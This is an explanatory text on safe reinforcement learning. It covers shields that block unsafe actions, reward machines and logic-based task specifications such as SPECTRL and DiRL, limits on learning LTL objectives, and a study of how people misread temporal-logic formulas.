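Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four domains and found faster learning in three. In the domain most like the corridor, a simulated car has to drive clockwise around a block, and hitting a wall brings a penalty and a restart. The agent with a shield learned faster and never crashed, while the agent without one was still crashing at the end of the experiment.

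In the water tank, agents with and without a shield all found the best policy, but the shielded agents found it much sooner. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the agent steers a submarine that rescues divers, the shield made no difference to learning. The shield enforced two rules: the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and it must not surface without divers while it has enough oxygen. It prevented every violation of these rules, but surfacing is only one part of the game, so the shield probably did not prevent most of the agent's mistakes.

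The third domain with faster learning was a pair of grid worlds, where a robot has to visit coloured areas in a fixed order without hitting a wall. Blocking unsafe actions was only one reason for the gain. In one version, the agent gave the shield a ranking of three actions. It could then update up to four value estimates per step (for the three ranked actions and a replacement if all were unsafe), while an ordinary Q-learning agent updates one. In the larger grid, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best path. Shielded agents that proposed a single action settled on a worse path.

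Violations also reduce reward in the grid worlds and the car task. As in Catcher, part of the gap between the reward curves therefore comes from the penalties and not from slower learning.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that can't tell exactly what state they are in. The shield keeps a list of all the states the agent might be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. It also blocks moves into dead ends, from which the agent could no longer be sure of reaching its goal, so it prevents some useless exploration as well as accidents.

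In Obstacle, one of the six tasks, the agent moves through a maze with hidden traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move will take it. An agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it can't crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps. So the shielded agent regularly collects the reward it needs to learn from, even before it has learned anything. REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly after each episode, learned this task much faster with the shield.

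Carr and colleagues also checked whether information alone would have the same effect. They gave an unshielded agent lists of its possible positions and of the actions the shield would have allowed. It still performed far worse in the maze than a shielded agent that had only the raw observations.

The shield helped much less in Evade, where the agent has to reach a door while a faster robot chases it. A random agent reached the door about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it, and the shield improved the trained agent only slightly. The shield often blocked no moves, and when it did block one, the agent could usually make another that was just as good. The blocked moves also rarely led to a collision, so an unshielded agent lost little by making them.

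### When caution costs reward

Another of the six tasks, Refuel, shows how a shield can lower an agent's reward. A rover has to cross a grid on a limited battery, and it can't predict exactly how far each move will take it. The shield makes the rover turn back and recharge just before it would risk running out of energy. The shielded rover may therefore need several attempts to reach the goal, and if episodes are very short, it never gets there in time. An unshielded agent breaks the safety rule and keeps going. Its battery sometimes runs out, but it often arrives in fewer than 13 steps, so it earns more reward. Carr and colleagues found that this advantage faded with longer episodes.

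A strict risk threshold can have a similar effect. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a two-player version of Snake. Each snake collects apples of its own colour, and a snake that runs into the other's body loses. With a threshold of 1%, the shield kept the agent away from any apple if reaching it carried a slight risk of collision, which gave the other snake time to finish first. A threshold of 50% gave slightly higher rewards during training.

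In both cases, the reward favoured risks that the safety rule prohibited, so the agent had to give up some reward to obey the rule. Neither result means that the shield was faulty, but a designer who looked only at the reward curve would conclude that the shield hinders learning.

### Learning the shield and the policy together

A shield that learns from the agent's own experience can also block actions that are safe. Suppose the laundry robot has never crossed the wet landing. A cautious shield must allow for the possibility that the robot could slip every time, so it blocks the crossing. The robot then collects no data about the landing, so the shield keeps blocking the crossing, even if it is safe.

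*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict between safety and exploration. Its program is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. Like the robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, its shield assumes the worst probabilities within estimated intervals, but the program estimates those intervals from the agent's own training data. It recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the agent can still keep the risk over the next 100 steps to 5% or less.

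The agent could get stuck if it always obeyed this shield, so it ignores the shield on 5% of its steps and picks any action at random, including forbidden ones. This leaves about five unprotected steps in an episode of 100, so the shield reduces the risk during training but does not guarantee a limit on it.

Brorholt and colleagues trained each agent 100 times in five simulated environments. In most of them, the learned shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. The price was sometimes a large loss of reward. In one environment, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in:

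| Training method | Reward of the final policy | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.4 | 99.2% |
| Shield with the true probabilities | 19.9 | 4.5% |
| Learned shield | 8.3 | 3.9% |

The first two rows show how much reward the agent gave up for safety when the probabilities were known. When they were unknown, the agent lost more than half of the remaining reward and was almost no safer.

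The result also depends on how far ahead the shield looks. When Brorholt and colleagues reduced the lookahead from 100 steps to 6, the reward near the gravity well rose to 24.6, but 47% of episodes were unsafe. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a dangerous one with a higher reward, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or less, the shield let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40% of episodes were unsafe. The agent took the safe road when the lookahead was 100 steps, and it had no unsafe episodes but earned about half as much reward.

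Updating the shield more often does not always help, because each update changes which actions the agent may take and the policy has to adapt. In several environments, the reward dropped after the first update and recovered later. In an environment where an ant has to get around a predator, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7% and made the average reward negative. In an environment with sinkholes, however, updating every 500 episodes gave a higher reward than updating every 1,000. A designer would probably have to find a suitable interval by experiment.

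*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) resolved the conflict in favour of exploration. Its shield starts without a model and allows every action until there is evidence that the action is dangerous. The program stores all past runs as a branching tree. It merges two points in the tree if the records that follow them are compatible and share a long enough sequence of actions and observations. If turning left led to a crash at one of these points, the shield also blocks a left turn at the other. The agent still has to have some accidents, but it can avoid similar ones that it has never experienced.

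Waga and colleagues compared this method with unshielded learning and an earlier shielding method on seven tasks, training 30 controllers per method and task. The new shield led to the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour on every task. Compared with unshielded learning, it reduced these episodes by about 77% in a car-racing game, but by only 20% in a small grid where the robot must avoid another robot that moves at random.

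The finished controllers earned the most reward on most tasks but were the worst of the three on two. In the grid with the other robot, 73% of their test runs were free of undesired behaviour, compared with 80% for controllers trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues suspect that the program wrongly treated some situations as alike, and that the shield therefore blocked exploration the agent needed.

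### What the agent has learned without the shield

An agent can behave perfectly with a shield without learning anything about the danger. Suppose the laundry robot has to make ten more moves instead of two, with a staircase on its left. With a penalty of 1 per move and a discount factor of 0.9, the true value of "forward" is about −2.3. A pre-shield has always removed "left" from the list, so the value of "left" in the table is still the initial 0. If someone switches the shield off, the robot will go left down the stairs because 0 is higher than −2.3.

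The obvious remedy is to tell the agent which actions the shield has blocked. As with a veto, a single penalty of −100 lowers the value of "left" to about −50, so the robot prefers "forward" even without the shield.

Könighofer and colleagues tested this remedy in Snake. They trained agents for 270,000 steps with no shield, with a shield that silently removed actions, or with an "informed" shield that also gave the agent a penalty of −100 for each blocked action. All shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. Every 10,000 steps, training paused and each agent played 1,000 games without a shield. In these tests, the agent trained without a shield was generally the safest.

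They ran the experiment with a cautious agent that earned most of its reward from apples, and with a reckless one that had an incentive to cut off the other snake. The silent shield taught neither agent to avoid collisions. For the cautious agent, penalties from a strict shield reduced collisions considerably, but penalties from a permissive shield hardly helped. The final results for the reckless agent show how much it depended on the shield:

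| Training method | Wins in 1,000 games without a shield | Wins in 1,000 games with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Silent shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

The penalties helped, but they didn't close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the shielded agent is penalized for an action that might lead to a collision several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent is penalized at the collision itself. A neural network also has to learn from these penalties which situations are dangerous, while the laundry robot only has to change one entry in its table.

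All four agents performed about equally well when a shield was in place for the final games. An engineer who can train an agent in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, could therefore train it without a shield and add one afterwards. The better behaviour during training matters much more for an agent that has to learn on a real machine.

The agents of Carr and colleagues did learn to manage without a shield, under different conditions. In this experiment, the shield was active for the first 1,000 episodes. After that, Carr and colleagues either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0. The agents kept learning during and after this change, so they could experience the consequences of unsafe actions. The table gives the average number of violations over the six tasks, in an experiment with 5,000 episodes:

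| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

Even agents whose shield was suddenly removed ended up safer than agents that had never had one, the opposite of the result in Snake. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. Without a shield, Carr and colleagues' agents often failed to learn the task because they rarely reached a reward. The unshielded Snake agent learned to play well, so it had less to gain from a shield and could learn more from its collisions.

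Phasing out the shield still caused 27 violations during learning. A designer can accept this if a violation is merely unfortunate, but the shield has to stay on if a single violation could kill someone.

The studies measured safety and data efficiency in different ways, and only two of them compared agents with and without their shield after training:

| Study | Safety during training | Data efficiency | Safety with the shield removed |
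|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | No violations with the shield | Faster in three of four domains | Not tested |
| Carr and colleagues | No violations with the shield | Generally faster, little gain in Evade, worse in Refuel with short episodes | Much better after a gradual phase-out than without any shield |
| Könighofer and colleagues | Better than without a shield | More reward for the same number of steps | Mostly worse than after unshielded training |
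| Waga and colleagues | Fewer bad episodes on all seven tasks | Similar number of steps, sometimes more | Not compared |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Close to a shield with the true probabilities in most environments | Large loss of reward in some environments | Not compared |

### Episodes, steps, computing time and human effort

Whether a shield speeds up learning also depends on how a study measures speed. In the corridor where "wrong" sends the agent back to the start, the unshielded agent needs 1,024 episodes on average, each about two steps long, while the shielded agent needs one episode of ten steps. The shield therefore makes learning about 1,000 times faster when measured in episodes, but only about 200 times faster when measured in steps.

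This bias affects real experiments too. A shield prevents early crashes, so each episode lasts longer and gives the agent more experience. Könighofer and colleagues therefore compared their Snake agents by steps. Alshiekh and colleagues reported reward per episode, which probably exaggerates the gain in their car task.

Waga and colleagues measured the same training runs in episodes, steps and computing time. Their shielded agents usually needed about as many episodes as the unshielded ones to reach the same performance, and sometimes fewer. They needed a similar number of steps on most tasks, but more on the two tasks where the finished controllers were worst. Training with the shield took much more computing time. It took 76 minutes instead of 3 in the grid with the other robot, and 168 minutes instead of 14 for a simulated car.

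The extra computing matters less when the environment is slow. The car-racing game already took about two hours without a shield, and adding one increased the total time by only 64%. On a physical robot, an extra hour of computing may matter less than an hour of wear and supervision, but this is a reason to use a shield only if it reduces the number of steps or accidents.

Shields that a program computes from a ready-made model usually take fewer resources to run. Alshiekh and colleagues' program took at most two seconds to build each shield, and Carr and colleagues' took between 2 and 167 seconds. In Snake, the program calculated the risks while the snake was moving between crossings. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. If the program hasn't finished when the agent needs to act, the agent must either wait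 or act without the shield.

None of these figures includes the time a person spends writing the rules and the model. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that this effort is worthwhile, but they timed only the program. The writing time depends on the person's training, and Pranger and Könighofer point out that many reinforcement learning practitioners lack the necessary modelling skills.

Learned shields reduce the designer's work but don't remove it. In Brorholt and colleagues' method, the designer has to list every possible transition. Waga and colleagues say that their method needs no prior knowledge of the system, but someone still has to decide what the shield should observe. For a robot on a pavement, they wrote a labelling function, a set of rules that uses the colours of certain pixels to detect the road, the traffic cones and the goal. Writing these rules requires programming skills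 and some knowledge of which objects matter for safety.

Modeling a shield can take more time than the shield saves in training. If a robot takes one step per second, an engineer's eight-hour day is as long as 28,800 steps, so a shield that takes a day to model must save more than that many steps to save time overall. In the corridor, it would save about 2,000. The engineer might still build it to prevent the roughly 1,000 failed attempts, or because many robots can use the same shield.

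## Tasks written as formulas or state machines

A shield blocks forbidden actions, but the agent still needs a reward to learn its task. A person can also write the task as a specification, which a program turns into rewards. The agent has this specification from the start, so it doesn't have to discover the order of the steps by trial and error.

### A state machine for fetching coffee

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A reward machine has a finite set of states, including a starting state. At each environment step, the machine's current state and the propositions that are true determine its next state and the agent's reward.

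Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee and then bring it to the office, never touching the plants. The machine for this task has four states, "no coffee", "has coffee", "delivered" and "failed", and three kinds of transition:

| Machine state | What the robot does | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | Delivered | +1 |
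| No coffee or has coffee | Touches a plant | Failed | −1 |

In all other cases the machine stays in its current state and the reward is 0. "Delivered" and "failed" end the episode.

The task needs this memory because the right action in a given place can depend on what happened earlier. For example, suppose a robot has to take coffee from the left cell of a three-cell corridor to the office in the right cell. It starts in the middle and observes only its position. If it always goes left from the middle, it never reaches the office, and if it always goes right, it never gets the coffee. Choosing at random in the middle works eventually, but takes seven moves on average, compared with three for a robot that remembers whether it has the coffee.

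An agent with a reward machine learns a value Q(s, u, a) for each environment state s, machine state u and action a. In the middle cell, it can therefore go left when it has no coffee and right when it does. If the robot could sense the cup in its gripper, its observations would already show whether it had coffee, and it could learn the task without a reward machine.

### Using one experience for every machine state

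The extra memory gives the agent more values to learn. But the agent has access to the whole reward machine, so it can work out the reward a move would have earned in any other machine state.

If the robot steps from the middle cell into the office without coffee, its reward is 0. The program then repeats the update as if the machine had been in "has coffee", where the same move would have completed the task and earned +1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of moving right from the middle cell with coffee rises from 0 to 0.5, so the robot starts learning to deliver coffee before it has fetched any.

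The same applies to accidents. If the robot touches a plant on its way to the coffee machine, the value of that move falls to −0.5 in both states of the state machine, so the robot doesn't have to touch the plant again while carrying a cup to learn that the move is bad then too.

The task of visiting four rooms in a fixed order has four unfinished states, so one environment step can provide four updates. The coffee task also has four machine states, but two of them end the episode, which leaves two updates per step. The additional updates take computing time but no more environment steps.

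This reuse is valid only if the environment would have responded the same way. If a full cup makes the robot slower, the program learns incorrectly from moves made without one, unless the designer includes the cup in the environment state. Reuse also can't supply information about places the robot has never visited. In a large building, the robot might never reach the office by chance, and would then have no delivery to learn from.

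### From a formula to a reward: SPECTRL

A specification can also save data by splitting a long task into shorter ones. The warehouse robot that needed ten correct moves in a row, with three actions to choose from, would succeed by chance once in about 59,000 attempts. With a waypoint after five moves, it needs about 243 attempts to find the waypoint and, once it can get there reliably, another 243 to find the goal. The total is about 490 attempts, provided the waypoint is on a usable route.

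*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2019) presented SPECTRL, a language in which users write such tasks, and a program that turns them into rewards. The language has four constructs: "achieve" a condition, do a task while "ensuring" a condition, do one task after another (written with a semicolon), and do one task "or" another. The coffee task becomes `(achieve coffee; achieve office) ensuring no_plants`. "Achieve" corresponds to "eventually" in LTL, and "ensuring" to "always".

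SPECTRL turns this formula into a policy in five steps:

1. The user defines each condition as a number that is positive when the condition is true. For "at the office", this could be 1 minus the distance to the office, and for "avoiding the plants", the distance to the nearest plant.
2. The program translates the formula into a *task monitor*, a state machine much like a reward machine. The monitor also has *registers*, which store numbers such as the closest the robot has come to a plant.
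3. The policy receives the monitor's state and registers as well as the environment state. It has a separate small neural network for each monitor state.
4. At the end of each run, the program calculates a single reward.
5. A standard learning algorithm adjusts the networks to increase this reward.

For a completed run, the reward is the lowest value in the registers. Suppose the robot stopped 0.2 metres from the coffee machine and 0.4 metres from the office, and never came closer than 0.3 metres to a plant. The three values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, so the reward is 0.3. To earn more, the robot has to stay further from the plants.

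Most early runs end before the task is complete, and these receive partial credit:

$$\max_j \alpha(s_j)+2C_u(d-D)+C_\ell$$

Here α measures how close the robot came to finishing its current stage, d is the number of stages it has finished, and D is the total number of stages. C_u is the largest size α can have, and C_ℓ is a lower bound on the reward for a completed run.

For the coffee task, D is 2. Suppose C_u is 10 and C_ℓ is −10. A run that gets within 3 metres of the machine but ends without coffee receives a reward of (1 − 3) + 20 × (0 − 2) − 10 = −52. A run that fetches the coffee but gets no closer than 6 metres to the office receives (1 − 6) + 20 × (1 − 2) − 10 = −35. Under this formula, a run that finishes more stages never receives less than one that finishes fewer, so the robot gains nothing by lingering near the coffee machine.

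Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on seven tasks with a simulated robot that moves on a plane, and report success rates of at least 97% on every task. The longest task was to visit five points in order while avoiding an obstacle. On the two longest tasks, however, only four of five training runs came close to 100%. The learning curves leave out the best and worst runs for each task, so they probably make the method look more reliable than it was.

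The experiment also confirmed that the robot needed memory. In one task, it had to visit a point, return to its starting place and then leave in a new direction. Two earlier methods, whose policies depended only on the environment state, performed poorly on this task and on the two longer ones.

### From a formula to a graph: DiRL

SPECTRL rewards the robot for finishing stages, but still trains it on the whole task at once. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) introduced DiRL, which trains a separate policy for each part of the task. DiRL translates a SPECTRL formula into a graph. Each node is a region the robot may have to reach, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to the next without breaking the safety rule.

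The graph may offer several routes, and DiRL looks for the most reliable one. Suppose the building has two coffee machines, A and B:

1. DiRL trains one policy to reach A and another to reach B. Test runs show that they succeed 90% and 80% of the time.
2. It continues from A, the more reliable of the two, and trains a policy to get from A to the office. This policy succeeds only half the time, so the whole route has a success rate of 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%.
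3. Reaching B succeeds more often than the whole route through A, so B might still lead to a better route. DiRL trains a policy from B to the office, which succeeds 90% of the time. This route has a success rate of 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.
4. DiRL returns the two policies for the route through B.

This is Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, where an edge with success probability P has length −log P. Adding these lengths is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Each policy starts training where the previous policy actually arrives, so the robot practises under the conditions it will later face.

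DiRL outperformed the other methods that Jothimurugan and colleagues tested in a simulated building with 16 rooms. It learned all five of their increasingly long tasks, while none of the others, including SPECTRL and two methods based on reward machines, got past the second. Some of the reward-machine agents reused their experience as described above, so reuse alone was not enough to learn the longer tasks. The number of steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. DiRL also taught a simulated robot arm to pick up a block and place it at a target.

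However, DiRL relies on being able to restart the simulator from any state it has already seen. A physical robot has to travel to the start of each subtask. Suppose a task has ten subtasks that each take one unit of movement. With restarts, attempting each subtask once takes 10 units. Without restarts, the robot has to go through the previous nine subtasks to attempt the tenth, so attempting each once takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units. Total movement would then grow quadratically with the number of subtasks, instead of proportionally.

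DiRL also trains each policy for a preset number of steps, even if the policy isn't improving. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses a "teacher" program that assigns short practice sessions. It assigns the available subtasks evenly at first, then more often assigns those on which the agent is improving. Once the agent can reach a node by one route, the teacher drops the other routes to that node. Shukla and colleagues report that this took orders of magnitude fewer steps than DiRL.

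### Letting the formula guide exploration

A specification can also influence which actions the agent tries. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kantaros and Wang, 2024) modifies the ε-greedy rule so that some exploratory actions move the agent towards the next stage of the task instead of being random.

The program translates an LTL formula into a state machine and counts how many transitions separate each machine state from completion. As the robot moves, the program also estimates a map from the results of the robot's actions. It looks for the shortest path to a place where the machine would advance. If several paths are equally short, it chooses the one the robot is most likely to complete. For example, suppose the moves on one three-move path have success probabilities of 0.51, 0.9 and 1, and those on another have 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The robot would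 complete the first path with probability 0.459 and the second with probability 0.324, so the program suggests the first, although its first move is less reliable.

The method tolerates errors in the map because the map only has to suggest useful actions, and the robot still learns its values from real rewards. In two smaller environments, Kantaros and Wang stopped updating the map after 30 or 100 episodes, and performance hardly changed.

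They compared three settings of their method with other ways of exploring. On grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, the ordinary ε-greedy rule often caught up. The differences were larger on a grid of 50 × 50 cells. The table gives the average probability that a policy satisfies the formula after the same training time:

| Task on the largest grid | Combinations of position and machine state | Best guided setting | Best other method |
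|---|---|---|---|
| Visit places in a set order | 17,500 | 0.71 | close to 0 |
| Visit five places in any order | 82,500 | 0.64 | below 0.05 |
| Patrol several places forever | 40,000 | 0.51 | below 0.2 |
| Complete either of two tasks | 160,000 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The setting that relied most on the suggested paths performed best on the last task but failed on the other three, possibly because the robot saw too little of the grid. A designer would have to find the right amount of guidance by experiment.

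### Repairing a vague specification

A formula can be correct and still give the agent too little guidance. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, describe AutoSpec, a program that detects which edges of a SPECTRL graph the agent fails to learn and tries four kinds of repair in turn:

1. It shrinks the target region to the part the agent has reached, and adds places where runs became unsafe to the forbidden region.
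2. It adds a waypoint, based on the midpoints of successful runs.
3. It separates starting points that led to success from those that led to failure, and keeps the successful ones.
4. It adds a detour through another node of the graph.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the repaired specification also satisfies the original. They tested several repairs on buildings with one specific problem each:

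| Problem | Repair | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target region includes a room with no way out | Shrink the target region | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route goes through a dangerous passage | Enlarge the forbidden region | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is unreachable from some starting points | Exclude those starting points | 40% | 80% |

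AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from almost 0% to about 60% in a building with 100 rooms, and from about 20% to 60% with random layouts. Each random layout required 4 to 7 additional policies, and average training time increased from about 240 to 390 seconds. The higher success rate therefore partly reflects more training.

AutoSpec needs some successful runs to build a repair. When Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with the teacher program of Shukla and colleagues, the teacher spread practice over so many subtasks that the agent never succeeded at three parts of the 100-room task, which left AutoSpec with no examples for repairing them. The teacher may save steps on tasks where progress is visible early, but this result suggests that it can give the agent too little practice on subtasks that need more.

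The proof also doesn't protect users from mistakes in the formula they wrote. If the user forgot to mention the plants, the original formula permits touching them, and AutoSpec has no basis for adding a rule against it.

### What an "avoid" clause does during training

None of these methods uses a specification's "avoid" or "ensuring" clause to block unsafe actions during training. SPECTRL can lower the reward of a run that merely passes close to a plant, but it calculates the reward at the end of the run, when the robot may already have knocked one over. DiRL lowers the reward when the robot enters a forbidden state. Kantaros and Wang end the episode with a reward of −100. AutoSpec enlarges the forbidden region using the last positions from runs that became unsafe, so those runs have to happen first.

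The learning curves in these studies show the probability that the agent satisfies the whole formula, but not the number of violations during training. Even for the finished policy, this probability doesn't distinguish between hitting an obstacle and failing to reach the goal. A policy with a 71% success rate might do either in the other 29% of runs.

Faster learning can still prevent some accidents because the agent makes fewer attempts. Suppose the warehouse robot hits something in 20% of its random attempts. In about 59,000 attempts, it would have about 11,800 collisions. A waypoint reduces the number of attempts to about 490, but the robot would still have around 100 collisions.

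Guided exploration may also reduce the risk of each attempt. Kantaros and Wang's program plans paths around known forbidden places. But in their experiments, a move took the robot to the intended cell only 70 to 80% of the time, so a short path next to an obstacle could still end in a collision. The robot also still took some random actions.

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, restrict the agent's actions while it is learning. The agent is rewarded according to an LTL formula, while a separate part of the program estimates how the environment will respond to nearby actions. It uses these estimates to judge the risk of reaching an unsafe state and rules out actions that are too risky. The method resembles a shield that learns its model during training.

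Such caution can adapt to experience. Suppose the program begins as though it had already seen one slip and one safe move, which gives an estimated slip rate of 50%. The designer allows moves beside a plant only if the estimate is 10% or less. After eight safe moves elsewhere, the estimate falls to one slip in ten moves, and the robot may pass the plant. This is reasonable only if the floor beside the plant is as slippery as the floor where the robot practised.

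The designer therefore has to supply a sensible starting belief and a risk limit as well as the formula. The program can't protect a robot that detects plants only by bumping into them. Violations also remain possible, because the program accepts some risk.

### Why tasks without a time limit are hard to learn

LTL can express tasks that never end, such as "never touch a plant" or "keep visiting both rooms forever", but this makes it harder to guarantee that an algorithm will learn them. Learning theorists often ask for a guarantee called *probably approximately correct* (PAC). An algorithm has this guarantee if, after a number of steps that can be calculated in advance, it will very probably have found a policy almost as good as the best one. The number of steps may depend on the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

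No algorithm can offer this guarantee for "never touch a plant". Suppose a robot has two ways of polishing the floor. The first never touches a plant, so its probability of satisfying the formula is 1. The second touches a plant with a probability of 1 in 100 million at each step. If the robot uses the second method forever, it is certain to touch a plant eventually, so its probability of satisfying the formula is 0.

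After a million practice steps, there is about a 99% chance that the robot has not touched a plant with either method. It then has no evidence about which method is safe and can only guess. More practice would help here, but for any fixed number of steps there is another environment in which the danger is too rare to show up.

"Eventually reach the office" has the same problem. One action might open the office door once in 100 million attempts, while another never opens it. A robot that tries forever will succeed with the first action and fail with the second, but it probably won't see the difference in a million attempts.

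*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2022) proves that an LTL task has a PAC guarantee only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) proves that no such guarantee exists for safety specifications in general.

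A time limit solves the problem because very rare dangers then hardly matter. If the robot only has to avoid the plants for 1,000 steps, the worse polishing method has about a 0.001% chance of failing, so choosing it by mistake barely lowers the robot's chance of success. To come within 1 percentage point of the best policy's success rate, the robot only has to detect dangers with a probability of at least about 1 in 100,000 per step. About 300,000 trials of each method would have a 95% chance of revealing such a danger.

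Another solution is to know the minimum probability of any possible transition. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 trials have a 95% chance of revealing a danger. But the designer may not know this minimum.

The successful experiments are consistent with these results. SPECTRL's simulated robot had only 40 steps to complete its task. Kantaros and Wang trained agents to patrol forever, but they claim only that the policy approaches the best one as training continues indefinitely. The impossibility proof concerns the worst possible environment, and many real ones are easier.

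Discounting has much the same effect as a time limit, because rewards in the distant future count for little. But it can also make the agent prefer a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose the coffee robot can choose between a quick route that takes 10 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, and a careful route that takes 30 steps and succeeds 99% of the time. If delivery earns 1, failure earns 0 and the discount factor is 0.99, the quick route is worth 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.81 and the careful one 0.99 × 0.99³⁰ = 0.73. The robot therefore learns to take the route that fails ten times as often. With a discount factor of 0.999, the values are 0.89 and 0.96, and the robot takes the careful route. But the higher discount factor makes distant events matter more, so the robot will generally need more data to learn a good policy.

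## How well people read and write formal rules

Shields and reward machines follow a formula exactly, even if the person who wrote it meant something else. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying such mistakes after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Their study, *Little Tricky Logic*, tested students and researchers over two years.

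### A ladder of rule languages

Many safety rules don't need the whole of LTL. The table orders four kinds of language by how much they can express, with the laundry robot as the example:

| Language | A rule it can state | A rule it can't state | What the writer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never enter X" | Never enter the stairwell | Stop while the stair gate is open | Which places are dangerous |
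| If-then rules | If the gate is open, stop | Stop within two steps after the gate opens | Whether "if" refers to a moment or a lasting condition, and which rule wins in a conflict |
| Rules with deadlines | Stop within two steps after the gate opens | Stay out of the bedroom until someone says "come in", however long that takes | How long a step lasts, and whether the current one counts |
| Full LTL | Stay out of the bedroom until someone says "come in" | Drop the basket in fewer than 1% of runs | What each operator covers, and from which step it applies |

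LTL can express every rule in the second column. It can't express the last rule in the third column because an LTL formula describes one run at a time.

Long deadlines are clumsy to write in LTL, because "within 60 steps" takes a long chain of "next" operators. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) adds time intervals and comparisons between numbers. In STL, F₍₀,₆₀₎ (distance < 0.5) means the robot comes within half a metre of its target at some time in the next 60 steps.

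### The missing "always"

The most common mistake in *Little Tricky Logic* occurs with a simple if-then rule. Suppose a designer wants a red light to be followed by a green one every time, and writes red → X green. Without "always" (G), this formula applies only at the first step. The following run satisfies it:

| Step | Light | Is red followed by green? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | red | yes |
| 1 | green | not needed |
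| 2 | red | **no** |
| 3 onwards | none | not needed |

The formula checks only step 0, where red is followed by green. The rule the designer meant, G (red → X green), fails at step 2.

The same mistake would disable the laundry robot's shield. Suppose the designer writes "gate open → X halted" and the gate is closed when the robot starts. The "if" part is false at step 0, so every run satisfies the formula. A shield computed from it would never block anything, and the program that builds the shield would have no error to report.

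A reviewer may not catch the mistake, because people also make it when reading. When Greenman and colleagues asked what Red → XXX Red means, some students and researchers described a rule that applies at every step. A reviewer who reads the formula this way will think it matches the designer's intention.

### Reading, writing and checking a run

Greenman and colleagues tested how well people could explain a formula in English, write a formula for an English sentence, and judge whether a trace satisfies a formula. The questions were about simple devices, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

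The first round was in 2020, when 90 students on a logic course wrote questions for each other, which brought up difficulties that an expert might not have thought of. Greenman and colleagues turned the most revealing questions into a survey and added the questions about traces. They gave the survey to 57 students in 2021, then parts of it to 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. Eleven students answered similar questions in 2022 while explaining their reasoning aloud.

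| Task | Errors, students 2021 | Errors, researchers 2021 | Errors, students 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a trace | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The rates in the first row include only the errors that Greenman and colleagues could classify, so the true rates may be slightly higher. People made the most mistakes in writing, the skill needed to design a shield or a reward machine. Of the 285 formulas that the 2021 students wrote, 47 had a problem with "always", usually because it was missing.

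These students had attended four lectures on LTL and completed a lab and two assignments, so they were not laypeople. But they had no tool to show them what their formulas meant. Such a tool might have prevented some errors, though it can't detect that a correctly analysed formula is the wrong one.

Other mistakes involve "until", "eventually" and "next". Each row of the table gives a run on which the mistaken reading and the formula disagree:

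| Mistaken belief | Formula | A run that exposes the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "Until" allows the second event never to happen | holding U delivered | The robot holds the basket forever, which breaks the rule |
| "Until" ends the first condition | motor on U arrived | The motor is still on at arrival, which the rule allows |
| "Eventually" refers to the first occurrence | F (red ∧ X G ¬red), meant as "red exactly once" | Red comes on at steps 0 and 2, which the formula allows |
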